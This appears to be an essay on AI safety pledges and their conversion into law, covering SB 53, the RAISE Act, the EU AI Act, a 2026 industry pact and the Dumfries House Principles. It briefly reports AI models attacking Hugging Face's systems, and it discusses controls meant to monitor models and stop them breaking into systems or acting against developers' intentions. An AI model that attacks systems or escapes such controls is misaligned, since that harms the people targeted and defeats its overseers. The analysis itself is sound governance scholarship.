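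The September pact suggests what competitors will agree to. It followed public calls from several heads of AI companies, above all Dario Amodei of Anthropic, to slow down frontier development, but none of its terms limits how fast anyone may train a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the deal as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The companies chose easy terms, much as under-rehearsed orchestras choose easy pieces in the argument of Downs and colleagues. But the government helped choose those terms, and the companies might have accepted stricter ones if the president had asked.

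### What happens inside the companies

AI developers file no equivalent of the compulsory emissions reports that let researchers evaluate Responsible Care. If one company monitors its newest model poorly during three months of internal use and another company monitors its own model well, outsiders may see no difference.

Leaks sometimes reveal what companies' public documents omit. On the day the companies signed the pact, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models attacked Hugging Face. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor reading OpenAI's public documents in the spring would probably not have learned this.

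In one respect, though, AI is easier to inspect than a chemical works. Escaped gas soon disperses, but a model's actions can leave a complete written log. With the company's permission, an auditor could check months of conduct that a factory inspector could not reconstruct. So the companies' conduct is hidden mainly because they choose to hide it, sometimes for good security reasons, and a law could change that.

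The pace of change in AI is a harder problem. Studies of Responsible Care used about ten years of data on much the same chemicals. AI companies replace their models within months and rewrite their safety frameworks nearly as often, so by the time anyone has measured the effect of a promise, the company may have replaced it.

### From company policies to law

Governments have already turned parts of the companies' frameworks into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework describing their capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights and use of outside evaluators, all of which had appeared in companies' voluntary frameworks. They must then follow the framework and publish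 their reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it.

SB 53 also covers some hidden conduct. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and the law bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice explains in detail how to fulfil those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still show in some other way that it fulfils them.

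| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who gets the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
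| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ enormously. Suppose that a company would lose 200 million, in either currency, by delaying a model as its framework requires. A fine of $1 million would not change its decision even if discovery were certain. If the company's turnover is €50 billion, the European maximum is €1.5 billion, and the threat of it outweighs the delay once the chance of having to pay exceeds

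$$\frac{200}{1{,}500} \approx 13\%$$

The fines in the American laws are small for a frontier developer, but the laws may still work by making breaches more visible and more embarrassing.

AI pledges led to law faster than the Rio Declaration did. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and California enacted SB 53 two years later. The Aarhus Convention came six years after the Rio Declaration, and the Escazú Agreement came 26 years after it. Legislators meet less resistance when they require what companies say they already do, and they can take much of the wording from the companies' own documents.

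The same history also supports a less favorable interpretation, that the pledges limited how strict the laws became. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger Californian bill. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The laws enacted in both states mostly require what the leading companies had already promised. This evidence is only suggestive, because heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors could have produced the same result without any pledges.

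### Making companies keep their own rules

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. Because each company writes its own framework, the law gives it a reason to promise less. The fines alone are a weak incentive to do so. A company with 20 firm promises and a 10 per cent chance of breaking each would expect to pay at most about $2 million. Lawyers tend to worry more about how a finding against the company would affect later lawsuits.

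In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy. Keeping the two separate lets a company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine if it breaks the additional promises. But SB 53 may therefore not have given legal force to the promises that people outside the company cared about most, including the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped two months later.

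In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that the framework required such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

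OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had High hacking ability and could also work alone over long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI had no conclusive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

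The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written. In a contract dispute, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, but they tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which would help OpenAI. Still, the Midas Project could only have complained to journalists before 2026, and now it can also complain to an official with the power to sue.

Congress has passed no comparable law. Duball reports that in September Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that rapid progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was elusive. President Trump opposes federal legislation. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes lawmakers preparing for new debates under a Democratic majority, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates offering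 proposals.

Federal AI regulation never arrived, mostly because the president opposed it and Congress was divided. The pledges, which the companies promised in 2023 to keep until regulation arrived, were at most a smaller factor. States passed laws even though the same companies had made the same pledges, and Congress has also failed for about twenty years to pass a general privacy law, a failure nobody attributes mainly to a pledge.

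Older laws may apply to AI companies sooner. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under a California law on computer access and fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that mislead consumers, could also enforce pledges. It began enforcing privacy policies in the late 1990s, when no general law required companies to publish them. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

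### The scholarly argument over soft law

*A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, then at Arizona State University, is the largest survey of such texts. It found 634 programmes from 2001 to 2019, including principles, recommendations, standards and professional codes, most of them from the last few years of that period. Only about three in ten publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing the programme or carrying it out.

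The survey found that few of the programmes had enforcement mechanisms. It recorded only what the programmes contained, so it cannot show whether those with enforcement mechanisms changed conduct more than those without.

Marchant nevertheless favours soft law for AI, mainly because technology changes faster than legislatures can act. A standards body can revise a testing procedure in months and apply it in many countries at once. Marchant concedes that soft law is weakly enforced and proposes indirect remedies. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that ignores a standard, a research funder could make compliance a condition of its grants, and a journal could reject papers from those who don't comply.

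Speaker Johnson's remark about obsolete proposals is what Marchant's argument predicts, though a politician who would rather not legislate also has reason to make it. SB 53 partly avoids the problem of obsolescence by requiring a company to have thresholds and follow them, while leaving their content to a document that the company can update quickly. The company may also use an update to weaken the thresholds.

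Brent Mittelstadt makes the sceptical case in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Many AI codes borrow the form of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt argues that medicine has four advantages that AI development lacks: a shared aim in the patient's health, a long professional history with settled norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and licences that doctors can lose. An engineer who ignores an AI code has no such licence to lose, and works for an employer whose interests may conflict with the public's. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) similarly found that breaches of AI ethics guidelines usually had no consequences.

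Seven years later, the comparison with medicine still mostly holds. No regulator can remove an AI engineer from a professional register, as it could a doctor. But companies now have better methods for testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and three jurisdictions penalize companies for breaking some of their promises.

The September pact divided commentators in much the same way. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but noted unanswered questions. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

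These positions are closer than they sound, because Marchant wants somebody to enforce soft law, and the laws that now exist borrowed heavily from it. The important disagreement is over whether pledges lead to statutes or replace them. So far, what has happened in the American states supports the first view, while the record in Congress gives no clear evidence for either.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

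In the Joint Commitment of September 2026, each of the six companies promised four "layers" of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length.

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and to stop them from breaking into systems.
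2. An internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of the others.

The companies will also meet regularly to update standards. They accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and promise to carry them out either way.

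Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that is true of any promise. On 3 December his AI task force and the companies added deadlines. The internal teams and outside auditors must be in place by 31 December 2026, and the control standards and board committees by 31 January 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the agreement as non-binding. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them. Even without a penalty, a deadline helps because anyone can ask on 1 January 2027 which companies have an auditor.

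Oddly, companies must hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. Hiring them early could help if they point out gaps while there is still time to close them. But auditors who help to write a company's rules will later be assessing their own work. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of Semafor's reporting, adds that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

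Among international declarations, the Joint Commitment most resembles those of the North Sea ministers, who were also few, set dates and met again to review progress. But the ministers promised to roughly halve certain pollutants, while the companies promised teams, auditors and committees. That makes the pact more like Responsible Care after 2005, when certification by outside auditors produced no detectable further cut in emissions. An auditor could confirm that all four layers operate "as intended" even if the company's aims were modest.

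It also matters who chooses the auditor, and the pact leaves that choice to each company. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The researchers then randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

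That evidence is unusually strong because the factories were assigned independent auditors at random. It doesn't apply perfectly to AI, because Gujarat's auditors measured smoke and waste water against fixed legal limits and a regulator could act on their reports, while AI evaluators have no agreed limits to use. But the temptation to please a client is the same, and with only six clients in the market, an evaluator could hardly afford to lose one.

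The pact improves on earlier corporate pledges in two ways. First, it requires a board committee to receive the auditors' reports, whereas nearly all the boards of companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement left the decision to sign to their chief executives. Directors who have read that a control is failing will find it harder to tell a court that they did not know. Second, the heads of the companies signed by name (OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI), and people in experiments felt more bound by their own promises than by other people's.

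The nuclear industry's self-regulator, INPO, had the backing of a government agency that could close a plant. Mascellino reports that the US president told reporters AI firms should police themselves, so a similar threat of enforcement against the six companies would have to come from California, New York or the European Union.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation's ten principles, published on 4 December, are much broader. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them all. They describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and caution at the frontier as common sense. Under the principles, AI must serve people and the environment, those with power over it should have to answer for it, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles cover the physical world as well as the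 digital one. They also hold that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and that it can and should improve work and education.

These are the Earth Charter's methods and style applied to a new subject. An eminent person brought together people from many fields, an independent body handled the drafting, and the result covers education, work, fairness and nature in a page or two of values that few would reject. Neither text provides for anyone to check compliance. At the launch, the King spoke of humanity living "in harmony with nature", a phrase from Principle 1 of the Rio Declaration. He has used the idea for decades and published a book called *Harmony* in 2010, so the phrase should not be read as a sign of Rio's influence.

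The Dumfries House text differs from the Earth Charter mostly in who took part. The charter followed years of public consultation, and thousands of organisations with little power over the environment endorsed it. The Dumfries House text came out of less than three months of confidential talks, but the participants included people from the companies that build most of the leading models. If such a text did change minds, it could change those of people with influence over how AI is developed.

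Reporters disagree about whether anyone signed the ten principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that the text has no list of signatories, and the Ditchley Foundation refers only to contributors. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, gave the clearest endorsement. He welcomed the principles on the company's behalf and said that developers must "ensure that safety sets the pace of progress". In laboratory experiments, promises people wrote in their own words worked better than prewritten ones, so Osborne's statement may commit OpenAI to more than the ten principles do, if he wrote it himself.

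Each principle has some more specific "practical implications". Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on Politico, gives the example that people should be able to appeal to a human if AI plays a part in a very serious decision about their health, education, security or treatment by the courts. An outsider could check whether they can, but the body that offers or refuses an appeal will usually be a hospital or court that bought the software, and as far as anyone has reported, none of those took part. A developer could honour the principle only by putting it into its contracts with customers.

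The principles could also help the companies resist regulation. Governments have used the Rio Declaration's right to development as a counterweight to environmental protection, and a developer could similarly use the principles' line about an engine of human progress. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who leads an association for safe AI, welcomed the text but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

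### Five predictions

The earlier record supports some conditional forecasts about these pledges. Each includes an observation that would show it to be wrong.

| If | Then | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The Joint Commitment's deadlines require only appointments and documents | At least five of the six companies will state by the end of February 2027 that they have met them | Two or more miss them or stay silent |
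| Each company keeps choosing and paying its own auditor | No auditor will publicly report a serious failing before a model's release in 2027 | One does |
| A leading developer openly weakens a costly safeguard and loses few customers | At least one close rival will weaken the same safeguard within a year | All its close rivals keep theirs |
| American law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks but sets no minimum standard | Firm promises will become vaguer or move out of the legal documents | Frameworks filed in 2028 contain more fixed thresholds and duties to halt than those of 2026 |
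| Nobody monitors the Dumfries House Principles | Speeches and perhaps laws will borrow their phrases, but no company will give up a profitable product because of them by the end of 2028 | Internal records or sworn testimony show that one did |

The forecast about deadlines is the most likely to be right. All six companies had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, as they promised at Seoul, so their record on promises to produce documents is good. Hiring an auditor is harder than writing a policy, but a company that can spend billions on computing can find one by 31 December.

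The forecast about rivals is much less certain. Banks left their climate alliance within weeks of one another. In August 2026, however, six months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic carried on. A company may also weaken a safeguard for reasons unrelated to its rivals, so a test of this forecast would need to check whether the company mentions its competitor.

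The forecast of vaguer frameworks could prove wrong if the European Commission used its power to fine companies. They might then write one strict framework to satisfy the Commission and use it in California too, because maintaining two would be inconvenient. Many manufacturers already follow the EU's product standards everywhere for the same reason.

If auditors reported nothing, that would only weakly support the forecast about them, since they might have found nothing serious to report. In a fairer test, the White House would send a second evaluator, whom the company neither chose nor paid, to repeat some of the checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat.
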